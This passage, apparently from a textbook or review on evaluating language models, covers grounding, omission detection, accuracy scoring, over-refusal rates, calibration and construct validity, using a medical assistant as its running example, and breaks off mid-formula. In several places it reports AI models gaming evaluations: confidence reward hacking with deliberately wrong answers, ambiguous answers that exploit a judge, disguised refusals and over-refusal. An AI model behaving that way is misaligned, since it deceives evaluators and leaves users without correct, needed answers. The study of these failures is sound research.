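*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a score for questions about images. Human annotators list the essential facts, and a judge then decides whether the response covers them and, separately, whether it contradicts anything known. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% of responses against 58.8%) but covered the essentials less often (59.9% against 67.7%). When a response had to pass both tests, the two were close, at 44.1% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Gemini. The coverage judge was unreliable, because it passed about 17% of the responses that human raters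 considered incomplete and failed 36% of those they considered complete.

The same paper, published in December 2025, compares models' scores on FACTS Grounding with their accuracy on factual questions they had to answer from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding but only 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on grounding and 57.1% from memory. Developers have since released stronger models, but these results still show that a good score on either grounding or accuracy is a poor guide to the other.

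The grounding judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 human-labelled responses, and their published precision and recall imply the following counts.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses it passed | Grounded responses it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

The benchmark's original three judges passed between 32% and 56% of ungrounded responses. Errors this large compress the range of scores. If the newer judges' error rates were the same for every model, a perfectly grounded model would score about 78%, and a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as less than 4. The error rates probably do vary between models, because o3 scored lower than a wholly ungrounded model would on this calculation, though that could also happen if many of o3's responses failed the eligibility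 filter. A hospital should therefore not assume that a score of 70% means 30% of answers contain an unsupported claim.

### Fidelity: from the source forward to the answer

Omissions may be more common than hallucinations in medical summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also cites an evaluation of GPT-4's emergency department summaries in which the two were almost equally common, with omissions in 47% of summaries and hallucinations in 42%.

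LLM judges are poor at detecting omissions, even when they are given the source and asked whether the summary leaves out anything important. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took clinical notes they had checked against consultation transcripts and planted one error in each, removing a fact in 298 cases and adding or altering one in 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than the original, where chance is 50%. Across eight judge designs, this happened 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% of the time for removed ones.

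In practice, a hospital has no clean version of a note to compare it with. When the judges saw one note at a time, the best of the scored designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine.

They got better results by turning the search for absences into a series of checks for presence:

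1. A model lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note.
2. For each fact, a judge decides whether the note contains it.
3. The system flags the note if a sufficiently important fact is missing.

This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that told the judge to carry out similar steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Fox and colleagues chose these flagging rules after seeing results, so the figures may slightly overstate performance. Even the single prompt, which caught more, missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. Human reviewers may not do much better. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, and about the same share of other errors.

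Someone also has to decide which facts are important, and a written definition helps most with this. When two advanced models graded the importance of medical details without guidance, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.177. A different pair of models, grading more items with a written rubric, reached 0.662. The improvement is large, but the change in models and items may account for some of it.

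To estimate importance, Lin and colleagues instead trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in the summary. For a new patient, the system picks the 100 sentences with the highest predicted importance, and a judge checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. Two doctors then reviewed the ten leading candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system in which a language model judged importance. However, if doctors have habitually left something out, the model learns to treat it as unimportant.

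A doctor's own summary is not a safe alternative reference for judging an AI summary, because it can contain errors too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes, and every one differed materially from its transcript. Some notes distorted facts rather than omitting them. In one, a doctor's "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A lenient grounding judge might pass that diagnosis because the transcript mentions a contusion, but dropping the doctor's doubt reduces fidelity.

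An assistant could pass both the fidelity and grounding checks by pasting the whole leaflet and guideline into its reply, because it would omit nothing and make no unsupported claims. The nurse would still have to find the lithium warning herself. A measure of relevance, such as the share of the answer that bears on her question or the time she needs to find the dose, would detect the copying.

### Accuracy: against the world

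FACTS Parametric, the memory test in Cheng and colleagues' suite, has 2,104 short questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. A judge compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. *Accuracy* is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly, and *attempted accuracy* is the percentage of attempted questions that it answers correctly.

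Each measure can be gamed in its own way. Plain accuracy scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. Measuring the share of wrong answers reveals this guessing. OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5, at 57.0% against 55.7%, but o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. By subtraction, o3 answered roughly 41% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5 31%, so a nurse would probably prefer GPT-5.

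Attempted accuracy rewards the opposite strategy, which is to answer only the easy questions. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and reached an attempted accuracy of 49.6%, just ahead of GPT-5.1's 48.7%. Overall, it answered 16.0% correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 43.2%. *HalluScore* has a similar weakness, because its annotators record every cautious answer as free of hallucination. A model that hedged on every question would have a perfect record. Publishing the rate of declined questions next to the error rate exposes both cases. (Whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right is a further property, calibration.)

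*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) recommends measuring how much usefulness a model loses when developers try to reduce its hallucinations. It argues that most gains on factual questions have come from models knowing more rather than recognising what they don't know.

Judges can also measure the wrong construct when an evaluator wants accuracy. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define two rules for labelling an answer as a hallucination:

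- Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if the reference answer fails to support any one of its claims.
- Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific claim that is false.

A correct answer with a true extra detail counts as a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but not under the correctness rule. For example, the reference answer might be "200 mg", and the assistant might give that answer and correctly add that the regulator lowered the limit.

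Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness, then prompted several judge models to apply either a faithfulness rule or a correctness rule. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 381 of the 499 correct answers (76%) as hallucinations. With the correctness prompt, it marked 76 (15%). Claude Opus 4.7's count changed much less, from 84 to 54. A control experiment with GPT-5 mini suggested that the difference came from the change of rule rather than the prompt's length or structure.

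Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right criterion when a model works from supplied evidence, as the medical assistant does. But a developer that applied it to questions answered from memory would penalise true elaborations, and training on that score would teach the model to give the shortest possible answer.

### Safety: harm and unnecessary refusal

Evaluators usually measure the two parts of safety on separate sets of prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) have judges sort responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The *harmful-compliance rate* is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. They tested 21 open-weight models, and the results on the OR-Bench benchmark show why a safety score needs both rates.

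| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

A model could get a harmful-compliance rate of zero by refusing every request, or an over-refusal rate of zero by complying with every request, so both rates are needed to detect these failures. A model can also do well on both, as Qwen does, or refuse often and still comply with many harmful requests, as Airavata does.

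Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates across their 21 models (−0.03). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no significant correlation among 72 models, which refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. But *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal. Different scoring may explain part of the conflict, because *SSP-Bench* appears to give safety credit for refusing harmful prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas also give credit for a helpful answer that avoids the harm.

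Improving one rate can worsen the other, even if the two are only weakly correlated across models. *OPIUM* (2026) strengthened an internal signal that makes Qwen2.5-7B refuse. Harmful compliance fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. A more selective method raised harmless compliance to 61.3% but reduced harmful compliance only to 27.5%, losing most of the safety gain.

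Developers now commonly report both how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it over-refuses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a high rate of the first and a low rate of the second. On cybersecurity-related coding tests, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refuses more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. Ulurmak and Kurban found that developers use different prompts, judges and numbers of attempts, so a customer can't easily rank the companies from these reports.

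Neither rate covers everything the nurse needs. Her question is harmless, so a harmful-compliance test would not include it. Answers A and C would pass an over-refusal test because they don't refuse, although either could injure the patient. These rates mainly measure misuse and caution. To find dangerous answers to harmless questions, the developer still needs pharmacists to count unsafe answers, or separate checks of accuracy and omissions.

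The over-refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. The detector in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a list of standard refusal phrases. An assistant could easily lower this rate by replacing "I can't help with that" with a friendly paragraph that never mentions a dose. That response would still be a refusal under the instructions *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gave its human evaluators, because it withholds the core information. A coverage score would detect this too. Judges also disagree more about harm than about refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges gave very similar over-refusal rates but substantially different harmful-compliance rates.

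People can also disagree about which requests are legitimate. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even when the request raised no separate safety concern. An over-refusal test containing only innocent questions with alarming words would miss these refusals.

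Finally, a nurse uses a whole product, which may refuse more often than the model inside it. Anthropic says that the safety classifiers that screen use of Claude Fable 5.1 for cybersecurity risks will block some harmless requests. With the earlier Claude Fable 5, some blocked requests were passed to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, so independent testers had to decide how to score the result. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The first set is closer to what a nurse would experience if her hospital's version has the same fallback.

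## Calibration and scoring rules that reward honest confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the medical assistant marks a hundred answers "90% sure", about ninety of them should be correct. Similarly, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which weather forecasters give a 30% chance. Calibration matters because a nurse might act on an answer marked 90% but would phone the pharmacist about one marked 40%.

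A developer can game most of the metrics described so far by finding something they leave out. But statisticians know how to score a numerical statement of confidence so that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting it. The standard measure of calibration lacks this property.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate *expected calibration error* (ECE), evaluators sort answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin *b* by its number of answers *n*:

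ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*q* − *z*)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose three versions of the assistant answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right.

| Version | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
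|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 |
| Discerning | 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 15% on the other 40 (6 right) | 0 | 0.105 |
| Overconfident | 90% on every question | 0.30 | 0.33 |

ECE penalizes the overconfident version but gives the other two the same perfect score, even though a nurse could use only the discerning version's confidence to decide which 40 answers to check. For this reason, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also report AUROC in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The uniform version scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the discerning version scores 0.875.

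This makes ECE easy to game. A developer can measure the assistant's accuracy on similar questions and have it print that figure as its confidence after every answer.

ECE can also penalise an honest forecaster, a problem that *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examines in detail. Suppose a forecaster says 50% before each of ten tosses of a fair coin, and six come up heads. She knows that neither of the two remaining events will happen. If she honestly says 0% for both, her ECE is 0.083, all of it due to luck with the coin. If she says 50% for both, six of her twelve 50% forecasts have come true and her ECE is zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the honest forecasts, at 0.208 against 0.25.

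Her trick depends on seeing earlier outcomes. A model taking a benchmark usually can't see them, but its developer can, and can adjust the model between runs.

Theorists have since looked for calibration measures without this flaw. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a squared version of the binned error rewards truthful reports, provided that the choice of bins doesn't depend on the outcomes. For forecasts made one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that no measure can be exactly truthful and meet two basic requirements for measuring calibration, though approximately truthful ones exist. Truthfulness alone is a weak requirement because, as *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* points out, a measure that gives everyone a zero is perfectly truthful but useless for evaluation.

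### Why the Brier score rewards honest reports

A *scoring rule* grades a stated probability against what happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score.

The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the assistant reports *q*. With probability *p* the squared error is (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it is *q*², so the expected score is

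*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimises the expected score.

The squaring is essential. If evaluators used the plain distance between *q* and *z*, an assistant that was 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so it would do best by always exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty. The logarithmic score, which is −log *q* for a correct answer and −log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper, but its penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, which causes trouble in training.

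A standard identity shows what the Brier score measures. Group the answers by stated confidence, and let *a* be the overall accuracy and *a*_b the accuracy in group *b*, whose stated confidence is *q*_b. Then the Brier score equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability = Σ (*n*_b / *N*)(*q*_b − *a*_b)²
- resolution = Σ (*n*_b / *N*)(*a*_b − *a*)²
- uncertainty = *a*(1 − *a*).

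*Reliability* here is a penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better. *Resolution* measures how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. All three versions of the assistant have an uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The uniform version has zero reliability penalty and zero resolution. The discerning version has a resolution of 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135, which brings its score down to 0.105. The overconfident version has no resolution and a reliability penalty of 0.09.

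When a weather forecaster is scored, the uncertainty term depends only on the weather, but a language model can change this term because it chooses its own answers. A model that deliberately answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have a perfect Brier score. A strictly proper rule therefore rewards honest confidence reports but not correct answers, which evaluators have to reward as well.

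### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy without recording the model's confidence. Accuracy counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently.

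Kalai and his co-authors reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other well-known tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, which encourages guessing even if nobody trains on the benchmarks directly.

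The same team's paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The models received the questions alone in one run, and in the other with instructions to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when told to guess |
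|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

o4-mini's lead on the bare questions came from its greater willingness to guess, since the lead disappears when both models guess. If the benchmark is supposed to measure knowledge, this is a clear case of construct-irrelevant variance.

The remedy is an old one. Some school and university entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues propose doing so in a way that sets a chosen confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

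*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9.

With the threshold at 75%, the discerning version of the medical assistant would answer the 60 questions on which it is 90% sure. It would gain 54 points and lose 18, for a total of 36. The uniform version is 60% sure of every answer, so it should decline every question and score zero. If it answered them all, it would score −60. Both versions have the same ordinary accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* points out more generally that even a well-calibrated model may have to decline a prohibitive share of questions to reach a low error rate, a problem that ECE does not reveal.

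Models usually aren't told how an evaluation penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the penalties in the prompt, a format they call an *open rubric*. They tested this on four models with an error-reduction method in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. When the prompt stated the equivalent of a 1-point penalty, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. It helped all four models at every stated penalty, although at zero penalty the researchers changed it to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

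Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which evaluates products that answer from documents, therefore keeps its scoring rule hidden from them. It deducts 4 points for an error, which sets the threshold at 80%, and measures how readily each product abstains as shipped. Hiding the rule is more realistic but makes the scores harder to interpret, because a product that answers whenever it is 60% sure would score badly even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

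### Benchmarks that penalise errors

The best-known current example is AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name. Its headline score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Anthropic also used a net score of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident, which is a low threshold for advice about doses. With a 3-point penalty, the same answers from Fable would score about 43.

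The leaderboard also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered partially. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-best rate, at 8%. Like attempted accuracy, the rate can make a model that declines most questions look better than it is.

Artificial Analysis also uses both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its overall Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. VentureBeat reported that each counted for 6.25% in an earlier version.

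This formula can penalise a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%, and it earns 10.04 index points from the two components. If it had correctly answered one of the questions it declined, the rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, and its total would fall to 10.00. The loss is tiny, but it shows that penalising errors is not enough to make a rule proper. The plain net score doesn't have this fault, because another correct answer always raises it.

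The rest of the index mostly gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, give credit only for a pass. Benchmarks that penalise errors are now prominent, but they still make up a small part of what developers compete on.

### Training models on calibration rewards

Penalising errors at one threshold checks only whether a model's confidence is above or below it. With the threshold at 75%, an assistant gains nothing by distinguishing 80% confidence from 99%. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to remove this limitation by averaging over all thresholds. Rescale the rule so that a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and an error costs *t*, and assume that the assistant answers only when its stated confidence *q* exceeds *t*. Averaging over every *t* from 0 to 1, and doubling the result, gives

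2*qz* − *q*² = *z* − (*q* − *z*)².

This is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already used it as a training reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to state a confidence after each answer, and compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone. They trained both versions on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs.

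| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on HotpotQA | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. AUROC also rose, which means the model became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On the other datasets, calibration error averaged 0.40 before any training. Rewarding correctness alone increased it, while the combined reward roughly halved it to 0.21, which is still a large error for a nurse relying on a stated percentage.

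The model also has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. When it reports honestly, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p*². This increases with *p*, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that too much weight on the Brier penalty can favor deliberately wrong answers. Doubling the weight makes the expected reward *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. If a model is 30% sure of its best answer, that answer has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near 0% has one close to zero. Tan and colleagues call choosing the wrong answer for its higher reward *confidence reward hacking*. They prove that the reward prevents such hacking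 only if the weight on the Brier penalty is no greater than 1, and they observed it on practical datasets under rewards that allowed it. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one can also give a wrong answer the higher expected reward.

Even with a good reward, training does not always find the best strategy. Wang and colleagues applied Damani's reward to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. Before training, the model had expressed less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of its responses, and reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. During training, the model shifted its reported confidence among a few high values until the average was about right. On a harder mathematics test, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

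Their remedy is to teach the model, in an extra stage before reinforcement learning, to use the whole range of confidence values. This improved both calibration and AUROC across five training methods. The difference between Damani's result and Wang's may come from the model, the data or both, but a developer who tracked only ECE would have judged both results successful.

Some developers reward abstention directly instead of asking the model for a confidence percentage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to answer the factual questions it can answer correctly and abstain on the rest. These tasks made up about 3% of its reinforcement learning. The developers found that this training moved the model along a trade-off between accuracy and abstention. They publish its accuracy, wrong-answer rate and abstention rate separately, because a single index can hide the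 difference between a model that guesses often and one that abstains often.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that reporting honest confidence earns the best expected score assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose a judge passes every right answer and also 20% of wrong ones. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then has a 76% chance of passing, so the assistant gets its best expected score by reporting 76%, which is calibrated to the judge's verdicts rather than to correctness. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges make such mistakes even in mathematics, where they sometimes pass long but incorrect answers.

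A model in training can also learn to exploit the judge. *KARL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to abstain, reports this problem when a language model was used to label each response correct, incorrect or abstaining. The scoring rule penalised errors properly, but the trained model began to avoid the penalty by giving ambiguous answers, which the judge could read as correct if they contained the right answer and as uncertain if they didn't. To prevent this, *KARL* first searches each response for fixed phrases such as "I don't know" and sends only the remaining responses to the judge.

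The proof also assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score, and a contest that rewards only first place breaks this assumption. Suppose two assistants are tied before a final question, give the same answer and are both 60% sure of it. If both report 60%, they stay tied, and a coin toss to settle the tie gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 70% instead, its expected Brier score on that question worsens from 0.24 to 0.25, but its chance of winning rises to 60%, because it wins whenever the answer is right. A developer that cares mainly about topping a leaderboard faces a similar temptation, especially when the leading models are close. Paying forecasters in proportion to their scores, instead of by rank, would remove the temptation.

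Even when every assumption holds, the assistant reports its confidence honestly only about the property that the judge scores. If the judge checks only whether each sentence is true, the assistant can omit the lithium warning, report 95% confidence, be right 95% of the time on such answers, and still endanger patients who take lithium.

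## Testing whether metrics measure different things

A developer can define and score grounding, fidelity, accuracy, safety and calibration separately, yet some of the scores may still measure much the same thing. Suppose one judge model grades the medical assistant's answers for both grounding and safety, and gives high scores to any fluent answer with plenty of citations. Both scores then mostly measure fluency and the number of citations.

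A developer has to examine the scores to find out whether metrics measure different things, because even careful definitions only describe what the metrics should measure. Psychologists began to work out methods for this in the 1950s.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

A metric has *convergent validity* if it correlates with other measures of the same construct. It has *discriminant validity* if it can be told apart from measures of constructs that should be distinct. Salaudeen and colleagues include both in their framework for AI evaluation.

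Two scores that measure different things can still correlate because evaluators produced them in the same way. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. The likely cause was a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every rating. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) concludes that every test result reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it, and that researchers can separate the two only by measuring several traits in several ways.

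Suppose the developer has 40 versions of the medical assistant, and both the judge and a panel of pharmacists score each version for grounding and safety. The correlations between the four scores form a small *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Grounding, judge | Safety, judge | Grounding, pharmacists | Safety, pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding, judge | (0.92) | | | |
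| Safety, judge | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Grounding, pharmacists | 0.55 | 0.28 | (0.80) | |
| Safety, pharmacists | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.78) |

The figures in brackets are *reliabilities*, which show how well each score agrees with itself when the same graders repeat the exercise. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for the rest:

- Different methods of measuring one construct should agree substantially. They do here, at 0.55 for grounding and 0.50 for safety.
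- Those two figures should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method. They are, since the latter are 0.25 and 0.28.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by one method. The pharmacists' scores pass (0.30), but the judge's scores fail badly (0.75).
- The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern under every method. Checking this would take at least one more construct, such as fidelity.

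The judge's grounding score carries some information about grounding, but it correlates more strongly with the judge's safety score than with the pharmacists' grounding score. Some correlation between grounding and safety is expected, because an invented dose is both ungrounded and dangerous. The pharmacists' scores for the two correlate at 0.30, which suggests that the real overlap is modest and that most of the judge's 0.75 correlation comes from the judge itself. The developer could not have distinguished real overlap from a halo effect using the judge's scores alone. Pharmacists can have halo effects too, so even 0.30 may be slightly too high.

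When Campbell and Fiske collected matrices from earlier research, most did poorly. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. Their ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but each correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. In another study, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, generally less than they did with parts of a test of mental alertness. The results therefore gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

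Campbell and Fiske did not set thresholds for the correlations. *Construct Validity*, a set of lecture slides by the economists Dell and Rambachan (2026), proposes writing the requirements as inequalities with stated thresholds. For example, the developer might require the judge's grounding score to correlate at 0.5 or more with the pharmacists' score, and at no more than 0.2 with the length of the answer. It would then report by how much the metric passed each test. Dell and Rambachan also warn that language models make it easy to generate many candidate measures and search among them. If the developer tries fifty judge prompts and keeps the one with the best matrix, that matrix will look good partly by luck, as the top scorer did when the developer picked it from forty versions.

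### When scoring format matters more than the concept

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to language models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

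In one analysis, Desai and colleagues compared the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which use several scoring formats. Two benchmarks tended to rank models more similarly if they shared a concept (regression coefficient 0.138), but sharing a format had about twice the effect (0.275). When they distinguished only between benchmarks that used a judge model and those that didn't, the effect of format grew to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared, so much of the similarity among the judge-scored benchmarks came from the judging.

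Tests of social bias showed a similar pattern. A model's rank for gender bias on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, predicted its rank for racial bias on BBQ better than it predicted its rank for gender bias on another benchmark.

BBQ's accuracy score also correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. In one BBQ question, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose which of them is strong. The passage doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "not answerable". A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

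OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, did not have this problem. It correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

Weak correlations are harder to interpret than strong ones. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently, which could mean that some of the benchmarks are bad or that the concept has several parts that can vary separately. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs of health that don't have to correlate with one another. The draft definition of safety for the medical assistant also has parts that can vary separately, because an assistant that gives correct doses may still omit warnings.

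### Factor models and item response theory

Anyone can read a matrix of four scores, but 48 benchmarks produce 1,128 separate correlations. A *latent factor model* summarises them by assuming that a few unobserved constructs produce all the scores:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one model's scores on every metric, and *f* is the much shorter list of its levels on the constructs, or *factors*. *L* is a table of *loadings*, which show how strongly each construct affects each metric, and *e* is the part of the scores that the constructs don't explain, including noise and effects specific to a single metric.

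The researcher gives the software a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each metric. The software estimates the loadings, each model's standing on each factor, and the size of each metric's error. The researcher then has to name the factors by looking at which metrics load on each one and deciding what they have in common. In an *exploratory* analysis the software estimates every loading, while in a *confirmatory* one the researcher tests a theory by fixing some loadings at zero.

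If the factors are uncorrelated and the scores are standardised, the correlation between two metrics is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed across factors. Suppose the judge's grounding score loads at 0.8 on one factor, the pharmacists' score loads at 0.7 on the same factor, and neither loads on any other. The model then implies a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between them.

*Item response theory* works with individual questions instead of total scores. In its multidimensional form, the probability that model *i* passes question *j* is

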